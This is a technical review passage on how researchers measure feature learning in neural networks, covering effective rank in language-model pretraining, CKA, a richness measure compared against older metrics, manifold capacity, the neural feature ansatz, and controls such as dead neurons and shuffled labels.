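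To look for such features, researchers train sparse autoencoders, networks that reconstruct each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The size of the dictionary isn't a count of the model's features either, because the researchers choose it in advance. Wang and colleagues trained dictionaries with a million directions on the attention outputs of Llama-3.1-8B, or about 240 directions per dimension. With the usual training method, 87% of the directions never activated on 10 million tokens.

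These dead directions were most common in layers with a low effective rank, where a randomly chosen direction points largely outside the subspace that the activations occupy. Wang and colleagues initialised the directions inside this subspace and changed the optimiser, which cut the share of dead ones to below 1%. Rank therefore helped in training the dictionary, but it could not be used to count the layer's features. Wang and colleagues also caution that the practical success of sparse autoencoders does not directly test superposition, which is still debated.

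### Sparsity and rank vary across a model

Measurements from one part of a transformer are a poor guide to the rest. Each block contains an attention step, which combines information from different tokens, followed by a feedforward layer. Wang and colleagues found that attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of their width, compared with about 90% for feedforward outputs and the residual stream. The difference appeared across layers and datasets, and in GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3.

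In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, researchers removed each type of output and then restored its leading directions one by one. Recovering 99% of the lost performance at predicting text took 39.1% of the dimensions for attention outputs, 95.3% for feedforward outputs and 96.9% for the residual stream.

Much of the low rank has been traced to the matrix that combines the outputs of the attention heads, the parallel units of the attention step. Each head writes to its own subspace of the residual stream. In a standard transformer, the dimensions of these subspaces add up to the stream's full width, so the heads can fill it only if their subspaces don't overlap. The measurements describe trained models, so the size of the gap alone doesn't show how much of it training created.

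A training setting can also have opposite effects on different feedforward layers of the same model, as it did in the ReLU transformer that Wild and Anderson trained. The table gives the share of neurons that were active at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens, for four peak learning rates.

| Peak learning rate | First layer | Third layer | All six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 37.4% | 55.8% | 77.2% |
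| 0.002 | 24.8% | 63.5% | 72.2% |
| 0.003 | 13.3% | 71.0% | 69.7% |
| 0.005 | 19.9% | 76.4% | 69.9% |

Raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.003 reduced the number of neurons in use overall, as the theory of large steps might suggest, but increased it in the third layer. A researcher who measured only that layer would have drawn the opposite conclusion. Few neurons stopped firing in the first 8,000 steps, even though the learning rate was highest then, but many did soon afterwards. Wild and Anderson take this as evidence that neurons don't stop firing merely because an unusual batch pushes them too far.

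They also tested whether a layer needs only as many neurons as it uses. In the initial run, the first layer was using 7,455 of its 32,768 neurons (22.7%) by the end of training. They then trained a new model, giving each layer only as many neurons as the corresponding layer had used in the initial run. If the unused neurons had been surplus, the new first layer should have used nearly all of its 7,455 neurons. It used only 1,364 (18.2%), and the model performed substantially worse. In their earlier test, however, switching off unused neurons partway through training had done no harm. The two results suggest that a wide layer helps early in training even if many of its neurons are inactive by the end.

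### Rank falls, rises and falls again in pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. Li and colleagues followed the effective rank of the covariance matrix through this stage in two families of models with public checkpoints, OLMo-2 and Pythia. The loss fell almost steadily, but the rank went through three phases:

1. While the learning rate was increasing at the start, the rank collapsed, and the models produced repetitive text that ignored the context.
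2. The rank then grew two- to threefold.
3. Later it fell again, as the variance became concentrated in fewer directions.

The phases appeared in models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, in both the middle and last layers. They may also repeat, since the rank of OLMo-2 7B's activations seemed to begin another rise and fall late in training.

To find out what the models were learning in each phase, the researchers compared Pythia's predictions with those of a much simpler model, which finds the longest sequence of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training data and counts what followed it there. About 89% of the matches were at most five tokens long, so agreement with this model mainly reflects memory for short phrases. Agreement increased as the rank grew and peaked towards the end of that phase. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, came afterwards,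 as the rank fell. Accuracy on SciQ improved in both phases.

A low or falling rank therefore has no fixed meaning. It accompanied repetitive nonsense in the first phase and better answers in the third. Gulcehre and colleagues had found a similar pattern in reinforcement learning, where the srank was low both before a network improved and when it failed.

Li and colleagues reproduced the phases in a small linear classifier with fewer hidden dimensions than classes, trained on data in which some classes were much more common than others. The common classes separate first, and the features then spread out as the network becomes more confident about those classes. When the network starts to learn the rare classes, no unused dimensions remain. Directions grow in proportion to their current size, so the strongest one grows most and the effective rank falls. This final fall disappeared when the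 classes were equally common, when there were enough dimensions, or when squared error replaced cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models.

Language models meet both conditions, because some words are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the width. That makes the explanation plausible, but the derivation also assumes that learning one example does not affect the output on another, which is false for language models. The researchers describe their findings on abilities as primarily correlational.

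The rank continued to change after pretraining. In Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, it rose during training on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. It fell during reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers. On competition mathematics problems, this last stage made the model more likely to solve a problem within 16 attempts but less likely to solve it within 256. The lower rank thus coincided with more reliable answers and a smaller range of solutions.

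Two studies support parts of the pattern. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained models with 254 million parameters on about 100 billion tokens and saw the rank rise and then fall, at different times in different layers. They could not have seen much of the initial collapse, because they saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps and the learning rate reached its maximum at step 2,000. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reports a sharp initial drop, a recovery and a late decline in Pythia-1.4B, using a different measure of dimension on 96 documents.

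Cheng and colleagues also compared four models. One started from random weights, and the others had first trained on formal logic, on artificial languages made of brackets, or on simple algorithms such as sorting. The model first trained on logic had the lowest rank in the later phase and the highest average accuracy on 17 language tasks.

| Starting point | Accuracy on 17 tasks | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
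| Random weights | 77.3% | 11.183 |
| Algorithms | 76.8% | 11.088 |
| Artificial languages | 80.3% | 11.074 |
| Logic | 87.4% | 11.074 |

Perplexity, the usual measure of language modelling, is lower when a model predicts text better. The model that started with logic and the one that started with artificial languages had the same perplexity but different ranks, so rank reflected a difference that perplexity did not. These results don't show that the lower rank caused the better accuracy, and they come from a single run for each starting point.

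Other evidence suggests that low rank may not itself cause poor performance. Earlier researchers had attributed some small Pythia models' decline in performance late in training to the low rank of the unembedding matrix, the weights that turn the last hidden layer into a score for each token. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) tested this with 108 models similar to OLMo. The matrix's effective rank depended strongly on batch size and weight decay, and performance stayed stable during very long training even when the rank was severely low. The paper measured the rank of weights rather than activations, but batch size and weight decay could also influence both activation rank and performance.

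### A model that lost its language

Roger and colleagues studied a case in which the rank fell as a model forgot much of what it had learned. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a pretrained language model with 28 layers and a width of 1,024, to forecast time series. They standardised each series, sorted its values into 1,024 bins, and assigned the bins to the first 1,024 tokens in the model's vocabulary, so that the model could process a series as text and predict the next value. For comparison, they trained the same architecture from random weights.

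At every saved checkpoint, they ran 10,000 time series segments through each model and computed the effective rank of each layer's covariance matrix. They also ran 10,000 Wikipedia passages through the pretrained model to examine its representation of text. The table shows approximate averages over the 28 layers.

| Starting weights | Input | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on text | Text | 165 | 25 |
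| Pretrained on text | Time series | 50 | 27 |
| Random | Time series | 440 | 10 |

The same training run lowered the rank by 85% on text and by almost half on time series. The perplexity on text rose, which means that the model was getting worse at predicting language, while its time series forecasts improved. Someone who measured the rank only on time series would have missed the decline on text.

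The model with the lower rank forecast less accurately. It started from random weights, and the rank of its activations fell to about 10 within 500 steps, but it learned more slowly than the pretrained model and needed about 6.8 times as many training steps to reach a given level of performance. Its initial rank was high because random weights spread the activations over many directions, not because it had learned rich features.

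The averages also hide opposite changes within the pretrained model. On time series, the rank rose in the middle layers, roughly the 8th to the 17th, and fell in the early and late ones. In the model with random starting weights, it fell in every layer. Roger and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that the pretrained model reused its middle layers for forecasting instead of learning everything from scratch. They tested only one language model and one collection of time series, so the pattern may not hold for other models or data.

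Part of the collapse on text may come from damage to the input vectors. The first positions in Qwen's vocabulary originally represented single characters and very common letter combinations. Assigning the bins to these positions let training change the input vectors of tokens that occur in almost every sentence. The later layers would then receive damaged inputs even if they could still process language. Restoring the original input vectors and measuring the rank on text again would show how much of the fall came from the layers.

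## What other measurements detect a change in features?

Sparsity and rank can miss a change in features. Suppose a layer has one neuron, which outputs 1, 1, 0 and 0 on four inputs before training and 1, 0, 1 and 0 on the same inputs afterward. Half the activations are non-zero and the rank is one both times, but the neuron now groups the inputs differently. To detect such a change, researchers have to compare the layer with something else, such as its own initial state, the network's outputs, the labels or the inputs.

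### Comparing a layer before and after training

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing two layers, or two states of one layer. Let X and Y be the two activation matrices for the same inputs, with centred columns. The kernels K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ have one entry for each pair of inputs, which is large if both inputs produce similar activations. Then

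CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result is 1 if the kernels are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. It is 0 for the neuron above.

Stretching some directions of the activation space more than others changes CKA, but rotating the space or multiplying all activations by a constant doesn't. Kornblith and colleagues chose a measure with this property because they proved that a similarity measure that ignores every invertible linear change can't distinguish between layers that have at least as many neurons as there are inputs, provided that the activations have full rank.

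Researchers compute the centered kernel alignment (CKA) between a layer's kernels before and after training. A value near 1 means the features barely changed, as in lazy training. The same comparison works for the neural tangent kernel, which covers all the layers but requires gradients for every parameter.

A low CKA with the initial kernel doesn't show what kind of change took place. Suppose a layer starts with 100 directions of equal variance. If training removes 90 of them, the CKA is √(10/100), or about 0.32. Replacing 68 of them with new ones also gives 0.32.

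CKA can stay high after a large change in features, because it gives most weight to the directions with the most variance. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) explains that this happens because CKA squares the singular values. For example, if one direction has variance 100 and 99 others each have variance 1, replacing all 99 leaves the CKA at 0.99, even though they held about half the variance. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports that CKA still indicated high similarity after removing principal components had lowered a model's accuracy by more than 15 percent. CKA can also change when the network's behavior hardly does. The survey describes researchers who changed the CKA between layers to values of their choice with little effect on what the network did.

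CKA values between 0 and 1 are hard to interpret. For example, the distances between three inputs at positions 0, 1 and 3 on a line are in the same order as those between inputs at 0, 1 and 10, but the CKA between the two arrangements is 0.94 rather than 1. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) analyses this effect in general. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) reports that different versions of CKA give different values on the same data. CKA is therefore most useful for comparing runs measured in the same way.

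Similarity measures can fail to distinguish lazy from rich training. In *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026), a rich and a lazy network looked nearly identical under canonical correlation analysis and a least-squares comparison, but a measure of how each network locally stretches its input space separated them.

### Comparing the last hidden layer with the outputs

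Nam and colleagues designed a measure of rich training to work without the initial network or the labels. It compares the last hidden layer's representation with the network's outputs. The measure is based on the low-rank bias of rich training, which in theory leads a network to learn only as many features as are required to produce its outputs.

A feature here is one neuron's activation, treated as a function of the input. If Φ(x) is the vector of activations in the last hidden layer, the feature operator T turns any function f of the input into another function:

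T\[f\](x′) = the average over inputs x of (Φ(x)·Φ(x′)) f(x).

The new value at x′ is an average of f that gives more weight to inputs whose activations are similar to those of x′. If no combination of neurons correlates with f, the result is zero. The eigenvalues of T measure how strongly the layer represents each eigenfunction.

The second operator, P, is a projection. It keeps the part of f that is a linear combination of the network's C outputs and removes the rest. The richness measure is

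D = 1 − CKA(T, P).

Centring removes constant functions from both operators. D is 0, the richest value, if the last hidden layer represents only the functions that the outputs use, all with equal strength. In that case, the earlier layers have already separated the classes. Extra features raise D. For example, with ten equally common classes, the centred outputs of a network that fits them occupy nine dimensions. D is 0 if the hidden layer represents only those nine, with equal strength, and rises to 1 − √(9/100), or 0.7, if it also represents 91 others just as strongly.

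Weak features hardly affect D, but they can greatly increase feature rank. Suppose the nine directions have variance 1 and 500 others have variance 0.001. The feature rank is 414, because the weak directions together hold about 5% of the variance, but D is only about 0.00003. D also depends on differences in strength between features, which an exact count of dimensions ignores. If one of the nine directions had variance 100, without the 500 weak directions, the exact rank would still be nine, but D would be 0.64.

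In practice, Nam and colleagues calculate the CKA between the matrix of hidden activations for n inputs and the matrix of outputs. This is equivalent to using the projection once the network fits balanced classes. With p neurons and C classes, multiplying the two matrices takes npC multiplications, hence the stated complexity of O(npC). For 1,000 inputs, 512 neurons and ten classes, that is about 5 million. Computing ‖XᵀX‖ directly for the hidden layer adds about np², or 262 million. This is still little work for a laptop, and Nam and colleagues report that each of their measurements took less than a minute on one.

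A D of 0 implies neural collapse under the conditions described earlier, but D also applies where neural collapse is undefined. For example, Nam and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to output a handwritten digit's value as a single number, instead of giving each class its own output. The trained network used only two features, one of them constant. D can also be computed on test images.

The measure has three main limitations:

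- **It covers only the last hidden layer.** The outputs are a linear function of this layer, so linear alignment is meaningful there. An earlier layer's features pass through further non-linear steps, and a useful one may have no linear relation to the outputs. Nam and colleagues found that earlier layers added little information, although SAM's effect on rank in ResNets was clearer in an earlier layer.
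- **It assumes balanced targets.** If one output function is four times as strong as another, the difference can come from the features or from the output weights. For two uncorrelated functions, D would be 0 if it came entirely from the weights and 0.25 if it came entirely from the features, although the outputs would be identical. This is a serious obstacle for language models, since some tokens are much more common than others.
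- **It doesn't measure change directly.** A network could start with features that match its outputs, train lazily and still have a D near 0. Detecting a change requires the value at initialisation as well.

### How it compares with three older measures

Nam and colleagues compared D with three other measures: the CKA between the current and initial kernels, the squared norm of the weights, and the within-class spread used to detect neural collapse. Researchers usually treat a lower value of each as a sign of richer training. The spread is the trace of Σ_b⁺Σ_W, where Σ_W is the covariance of the activations around their class means, Σ_b is the covariance of the class means, and ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse.

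The first test used strong weight decay and a negligible learning rate, so that a fully connected network's weights shrank without the network learning to recognise MNIST digits. Its accuracy was about 10% before and after. The second test reused the earlier runs with targets divided by 0.2, 2 and 20. A larger divisor should make training lazier.

| Measure | Before decay | After decay | Targets ÷ 0.2 | Targets ÷ 2 | Targets ÷ 20 |
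|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.59 | 1.0 | 0.049 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| CKA with initial kernel | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.068 | 0.041 | 0.052 |
| Squared weight norm | 3.1 × 10³ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.4 × 10³ | 3.2 × 10³ | 3.2 × 10³ |
| Within-class spread | 1.2 × 10⁵ | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2.3 × 10⁴ | 3.2 × 10³ | 8.1 × 10² |

In the first test, the three older measures all fell, which would normally suggest rich training, but D rose to its least rich value. In the second test, only D followed the expected order, and the within-class spread followed the exact reverse.

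The comparison is unfair to the within-class spread. The spread is defined as a ratio, so shrinking all activations by the same factor should leave it unchanged. But Nam and colleagues added 10⁻⁴ to the diagonal of Σ_b to stabilise the calculation. Ten class means span at most nine dimensions after centring, so in every other direction the calculation divides the variance by 10⁻⁴. The reported spreads are therefore roughly 10,000 times the plain within-class variance, which fell from 15.6 to 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ in the first test. This drop mostly reflects smaller activations, and the measure might have behaved differently without the added constant.

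The two measures based on CKA don't depend on the overall scale of the activations, so uniform shrinkage can't explain why they changed in the first test. The activations must have changed in some other way too, perhaps because the biases became relatively more important as the weights shrank. The drop in CKA with the initial kernel therefore reflected a real change in the activations, but it wasn't evidence that the network had learned something.

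In the second test, the last layer's kernel had a CKA of only 0.052 with its initial state, even with the targets divided by 20. The features had changed almost completely, so the network was not lazy by the definition of lazy training. Its D was high even so, because the last layer kept many features the outputs did not need. In these runs, the CKA with the initial kernel was already so low that it could hardly distinguish between degrees of richness.

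Nam and colleagues ran a more direct check with a convolutional network on MNIST. When they trained only the output layer, the hidden features could not change, and D was 0.51. When they trained every layer, D was 0.043. The difference in test accuracy was fairly small, at 96.8% and 99.1% respectively.

### Grokking and batch normalisation

D also fell during grokking. Nam and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97. Between steps 200 and 3,000, its test accuracy rose from 5.2% to 99.8% and D fell from 0.51 to 0.11. Training accuracy was 100% at both steps, so D detected a change that training accuracy did not. But two checkpoints cannot show whether the features changed suddenly or gradually.

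Batch normalisation, which standardises each neuron's values across a batch of inputs, had a similarly large effect. A VGG-16 image classifier trained on CIFAR-100 had a D of 0.66 without it and 0.073 with it. Both networks fit the training images almost perfectly, but test accuracy was 21.7% without batch normalisation and 72.0% with it. With batch normalisation, only about 100 features had significant strength, matching the number of classes, whereas without it the strengths fell off slowly across all 4,096 features.

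Nam and colleagues report, as a new observation, that batch normalisation can move a network from lazy to rich training. This may be one reason the method helps, but batch normalisation also changes the scale of the activations and how easily the network trains. The experiment doesn't separate these effects from the effect of richer features.

D also depended on the amount of training data. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, both D and the test error began to fall faster with more data at around 1,000 training images.

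### Manifold capacity

Manifold capacity uses the labels to measure how easily a layer's activations can be separated into classes. The activations for all inputs of one class form a cloud, which this literature calls a manifold. To find the capacity, one projects the clouds onto n random dimensions, randomly assigns each whole cloud to one of two groups, and checks whether a flat boundary through the origin can separate the groups. The capacity for C classes is about C/n\*, where n\* is the number of dimensions at which such a boundary exists half the time.

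If ten classes have each collapsed to a single point, five dimensions are enough, so the capacity is 2. If the clouds are so wide and tangled that separating them takes 50 dimensions, it is 0.2. An approximation shows what determines the capacity:

capacity ≈ (1 + 1/R²)/d,

where R is the radius of the clouds relative to the distance of their centres from the origin, and d is their effective dimension. For R = 1 and d = 10, the capacity is 0.2. Halving the dimension raises it to 0.4, and halving the radius instead raises it to 0.5.

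*Understanding Feature Learning in Neural Networks via Manifold Capacity and Effective Geometry* (Chou, Le and colleagues, 2024) proposed using the increase in manifold capacity during training to measure feature learning. The same group developed the idea in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025), varying the output scale of networks to move them from lazy to rich training. Capacity increased as training became richer in VGG-11 and ResNet-18. In two-layer networks, it distinguished between the settings better than weight changes or the alignment between kernels and labels did.

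They also proved that after one gradient step in a wide two-layer network with fixed random output weights, a larger learning rate gives a higher capacity, and a higher capacity gives a higher accuracy. The proof covers only the first step, because its main approximation may fail after that.

Measuring capacity can show whether a network learned more because it started with worse features. Earlier research found that recurrent networks, which process inputs over time, change their weights more if their initial weights have low rank. Chou and colleagues found that capacity at the end of training was about the same regardless of initial rank, but the low-rank networks started with a lower capacity and so had more to learn. Their final features also had a larger radius and a smaller dimension, a difference that can't be seen from capacity alone.

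The same paper shows that richer training can hurt performance on later tasks. The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 and then fitted a linear classifier for CIFAR-100 to their last-layer features. As training became richer, accuracy on CIFAR-100 first rose and then dropped sharply, with no such drop on CIFAR-10. The capacity for the CIFAR-100 classes fell along with the accuracy, mainly because of a larger radius in VGG-11 and a larger dimension in ResNet-18, so neither quantity alone would have predicted the drop in accuracy in both networks.

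*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) used the critical dimension, which is essentially n\*, to study when features change during grokking. The critical dimension fell gradually. Across three artificial tasks, roughly 20–80% of the total fall on training data, and 5–50% on test data, came before test accuracy began to improve. If the network had switched abruptly from lazy to rich training, the critical dimension should have stayed level until then. The fall in D from 0.51 to 0.11 is therefore compatible with gradual feature learning that the output layer could not yet use on new data.

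They also re-examined a network that had seemed to grok on MNIST when trained on only 1,000 images, starting from unusually large weights. While test accuracy was low, the critical dimension rose and a newly fitted linear classifier became less accurate, so training was making the features worse. With normal initial weights and the full training set, the delay in generalization disappeared.

### Which parts of the input affect the output?

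A measure of hidden activations doesn't show what the network responds to. One way to find out is to differentiate the output with respect to the input and compute the average gradient outer product,

G = the average over inputs x of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ.

For a direction z of length 1, zᵀGz is the average squared rate at which the output changes as the input moves along z. The neural feature ansatz is the hypothesis that training makes the first layer's weights reflect these sensitivities:

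W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ G^α for some α > 0.

If the Neural Feature Ansatz holds, the first layer gives the most weight to the input directions that affect the output most. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that it holds with exponent α = 1/L for linear networks with L layers, trained with infinitesimal steps from balanced initial weights. With weight decay, it holds increasingly closely as training continues, even if the initial weights are not balanced.

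Non-linear networks can violate it even when they compute exactly the right function. For f(x) = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂), two neurons are enough, one for each input, so W₁ᵀW₁ is the identity matrix. If the inputs are spread evenly around the origin, both terms are active a quarter of the time, and

G = ¼ × \[2 1; 1 2\].

No power of this matrix is proportional to the identity. Agreement with the ansatz also needs a baseline, because in one five-layer linear network the cosine similarity between the two sides was already 0.915 before training and rose to 1.000.

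The gradient product G can show whether a network has learned the relevant input directions, but not whether its outputs are correct. Adding a constant to every output leaves G unchanged, however large the error. Tansley and colleagues also constructed the reverse case, using a true function with tiny, rapid ripples. A network that doesn't reproduce the ripples is nearly correct on almost every input, but its G is very different from the true function's.

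Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024), in *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, tested more directly which features of the data a network uses. Each input in their artificial task consisted of 16 pairs of numbers, and any one pair was enough to identify the correct class. They trained a small network at a fixed learning rate and then continued at a low one. They then tested it on inputs in which only one pair was informative and the others lay on the boundary between the classes. High accuracy meant that the network relied on that pair.

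With low initial learning rates, the network had similar accuracy on all 16 pairs and generalised poorly because it had learned none of them reliably. With moderate rates, just above the highest rate at which training converged, it relied much more on some pairs than on others. Accuracy on ordinary test data after the low-rate phase was also highest in this range. At still higher rates, the network became less selective and less accurate. The preferred pairs varied with the random initial weights, so the 16 accuracies were sorted within each run before being averaged over 50 runs.

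They then looked for the same pattern in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, where nobody knows the full set of useful features. They split each test image into its constant background colour and its low, middle and high spatial frequencies, with higher frequencies carrying finer detail. They then tested the network on one component at a time. At low learning rates, the network relied about equally on all the components, with a slight preference for background colour and low frequencies. At moderate rates, it relied mainly on the middle frequencies, which earlier research had linked to good generalisation. This preference weakened at higher rates. The pattern also appeared in a more standard training setup with momentum, weight decay and data augmentation.

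Andriushchenko and colleagues had found that large steps made hidden activations sparser, but Sadrtdinov and colleagues found that selectivity peaked at moderate learning rates. The two results don't conflict, because a layer with few active neurons can still combine many input features. The richness measure also peaked at a moderate rate when Nam and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100:

| Learning rate | D | Test accuracy |
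|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.053 | 66.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 78.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.039 | 74.5% |

The frequency test is less conclusive than the artificial-data test. An image containing only one range of frequencies looks nothing like a training photograph, so a network might fail on it even if it normally uses that range. The test also misses features that combine several ranges. Sadrtdinov and colleagues caution that relying on a few features may not always help, because some features that predict the training labels may be misleading on new data. In their artificial task, all 16 features remained equally reliable at test time, so this risk did not arise.

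## Can sparsity and rank tell feature learning from other changes?

Sparsity and rank alone can't distinguish feature learning from other changes in a network. Rank can fall without changing the function the network computes, and both measures can stay the same when a layer comes to represent something entirely different. Both can also be low in networks that have only memorised random labels. Researchers therefore need controls to show that a low value reflects feature learning.

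### Same function, different rank

Suppose a layer has four ReLU neurons, and each of four inputs activates only one neuron, a different one for each input, with strength 1. The four columns of the activation matrix are orthogonal and equally long, so the effective rank is 4. Multiplying one neuron's incoming weights and bias by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the network's function unchanged, as in the earlier example of feature rank. But the singular values become 100, 1, 1 and 1, and the effective rank falls to 1.18.

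The feature sparsity coefficient stays at 25%, because rescaling a neuron doesn't change which inputs it fires on or how it correlates with other neurons. Comparing the layer before and after the rescaling is also misleading, because the CKA is only 0.58, which would normally suggest a large change in features.

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) describes the same weakness in estimates of intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to describe the activations locally. Multiplying one coordinate by a large factor reduces the measured dimension to about one, even though the activations still vary in the others.

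Gradient descent with infinitesimal steps would not rescale a neuron this way, because it keeps the difference between the squared sizes of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights constant. Large steps, weight decay and the Adam optimiser don't preserve that difference. Rescaling itself adds no feature, but it does affect later training, since the gradient becomes 100 times larger for the outgoing weights and 100 times smaller for the incoming ones.

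### Same rank, different features

Two layers can also have the same sparsity and rank while representing different features. Suppose a collection of photographs shows equally many cats and dogs, and half the photographs of each animal were taken in daylight and half at night. One layer has a neuron that outputs 1 for cats and 0 otherwise, and another that does the same for dogs. A second layer has one such neuron for day and one for night. The two activation matrices contain the same rows in a different order, so they have the same singular values, the same correlations between neurons and the same number of zeros. Yet a linear classifier could identify every animal from the first layer, but would do no better than chance using the second.

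Reordering the rows of an activation matrix doesn't change any of the measures of sparsity or rank, because none of them depends on which input produced which row. This holds for a layer of any size.

### Dead neurons

Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, each firing on half the inputs. If 40 of them stop firing and the other 60 don't change, the feature sparsity coefficient falls from 50% to 30% and the feature rank falls from 99 to 60, even though the layer has learned nothing.

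Gulcehre and colleagues counted dead neurons in the last hidden layer of their Q-networks. Larger learning rates and smaller batches led to more dead neurons and a lower srank. If η of a layer's n neurons are dead, its srank can be at most n − η. The researchers attribute the collapse in srank late in training to dead neurons.

Part of their evidence comes from networks that use tanh, whose neurons don't get stuck at zero the way ReLU neurons do. Switching from ReLU to tanh raised the final srank by about 67. The researchers also compared the normalised scores of networks with an srank above and below the median in two Atari games. The table shows the differences.

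| Game | ReLU | tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 0.089 | 0.009 |
| Gravitar | 1.146 | 0.185 |

High rank was associated with much better scores only in the ReLU networks. Some of its apparent benefit may therefore come from having few dead neurons, though using tanh also changes training in other ways. The researchers call these differences treatment effects but warn that the differences may not be causal, because nobody set the rank directly.

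*Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of how networks lose the ability to keep learning, reports that resetting dead or nearly inactive neurons raises the rank at the end of training, but says the exact causal relationship remains unclear. The upper limit n − η often explains little of a low srank. In a layer of 512 neurons with 200 dead ones, the limit is 312, so an srank of 20 would need a further explanation.

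Researchers can check whether dead neurons explain a low sparsity coefficient by recording how often each neuron fires. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) did this for T5, a language model with ReLUs. About 50% of its activations were non-zero before training and 2.7% afterwards. The first layer of a trained T5 had no dead neurons when tested on 409,600 tokens. About 93.5% of its neurons fired on fewer than 10% of the tokens, so this layer was sparse because its neurons were selective. The least active neuron fired on about 0.001% of the tokens, or roughly four times, so a test on a few thousand tokens would probably have counted it as dead.

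To check whether dead neurons explain a fall in rank, one can take the activations from before training, delete the columns of the neurons that later died, and compute the rank of the rest. Deleting the dead neurons from the trained layer wouldn't help, because that doesn't change its singular values. In the example with 100 neurons, the rank computed from the earlier activations is 60, the same as after training, so the dead neurons account for the whole fall. If the trained layer's rank is much lower than the rank computed this way, the surviving neurons must have changed as well.

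Dead neurons don't rule out feature learning either. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' teacher-student experiment with SAM, most of the neurons died while the network became better at copying the teacher.

### Sparsity appears even when there is nothing to learn

Shuffling the training labels removes the connection between images and classes, so a network can fit the labels only by memorising them. If a measure gives the same value with true and shuffled labels, it can't show that a network has learned the classes.

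Li and colleagues tested sparsity in this way with a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of 14 million images in 21,000 classes. They also replaced the images with random pixels. In the most extreme version, they generated a new random image and label for every training example.

| Training data | Active neurons per input |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | About 50% |
| Real images, random labels | Below 10% in every layer |
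| Random images | Below 10% in every layer |
| New random images and labels throughout | About 10–20% in the middle layers |

These figures are the fractions of activations that are non-zero, without merging correlated neurons. Merging can only lower them, so the feature sparsity coefficient would have fallen as well. Training with up to 70% of the labels randomised made the activations sparser than training on the correct labels.

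The last row of the table is the strongest evidence against sparsity as a measure of feature learning. The network never saw the same example twice, so it could neither generalise nor memorise, but its activations became much sparser.

Li and colleagues offer an explanation based on the first steps of training. Let h be the last hidden layer's activations, V the output weights and y the target. For the squared error ½‖Vh − y‖², the derivative with respect to an active neuron's output hᵢ is

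vᵢ·(Vh − y),

where vᵢ is the column of V for that neuron. If the output weights are random, independent and have mean zero, every term averages to zero except the one that contains vᵢ twice. The average derivative is therefore hᵢ times the average of ‖vᵢ‖², which is positive whatever the target is. Gradient descent thus begins by pushing down the active neurons, even if the labels are meaningless. The argument stops applying once V has adapted to the labels, but in T5 the activations kept getting sparser for some time after the start.

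### Rank and richness with shuffled labels

Nam and colleagues ran a similar test of D, their richness measure, which compares the last hidden layer with the network's outputs. A lower D means richer training. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different shares of the labels shuffled, and every network reached 100% training accuracy.

| Labels shuffled | Test accuracy | D |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 0.031 |
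| 10% | 66.1% | 0.042 |
| All | 9.5% | 0.034 |

With all the labels shuffled, the network did no better than guessing on new images, but its D was almost the same as with the true labels.

Suppose two networks reach complete neural collapse, one trained with true labels and one with shuffled labels. Each maps all the training images with the same label to a single point, and shuffling doesn't change how many images have each label. The two activation matrices therefore contain the same rows in a different order, apart from a rotation and a change of scale. On the training images, the feature rank is 9 for both networks, and any other formula based on the relative sizes of the singular values also gives the same value for both.

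Some measures of dimension respond to memorisation before this point. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) summarises a 2019 study by Ansuini and colleagues, who estimated the intrinsic dimension of the last hidden layer. This dimension fell throughout training with true labels, but with noisy labels it fell at first and then rose as the network overfitted. Intrinsic dimension differs from rank, since points on a circle have an intrinsic dimension of one but occupy two dimensions. Even so, the result shows that tracking a measure through training can reveal a difference that a single measurement might miss.

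Memorisation can also lower a measure of dimension. In *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 with some labels shuffled. They measured the radius and dimension of each class's cloud of activations, as in the work on manifold capacity. As the network memorised the wrong labels, the clouds for mislabelled images shrank in radius and dimension in the last layers.

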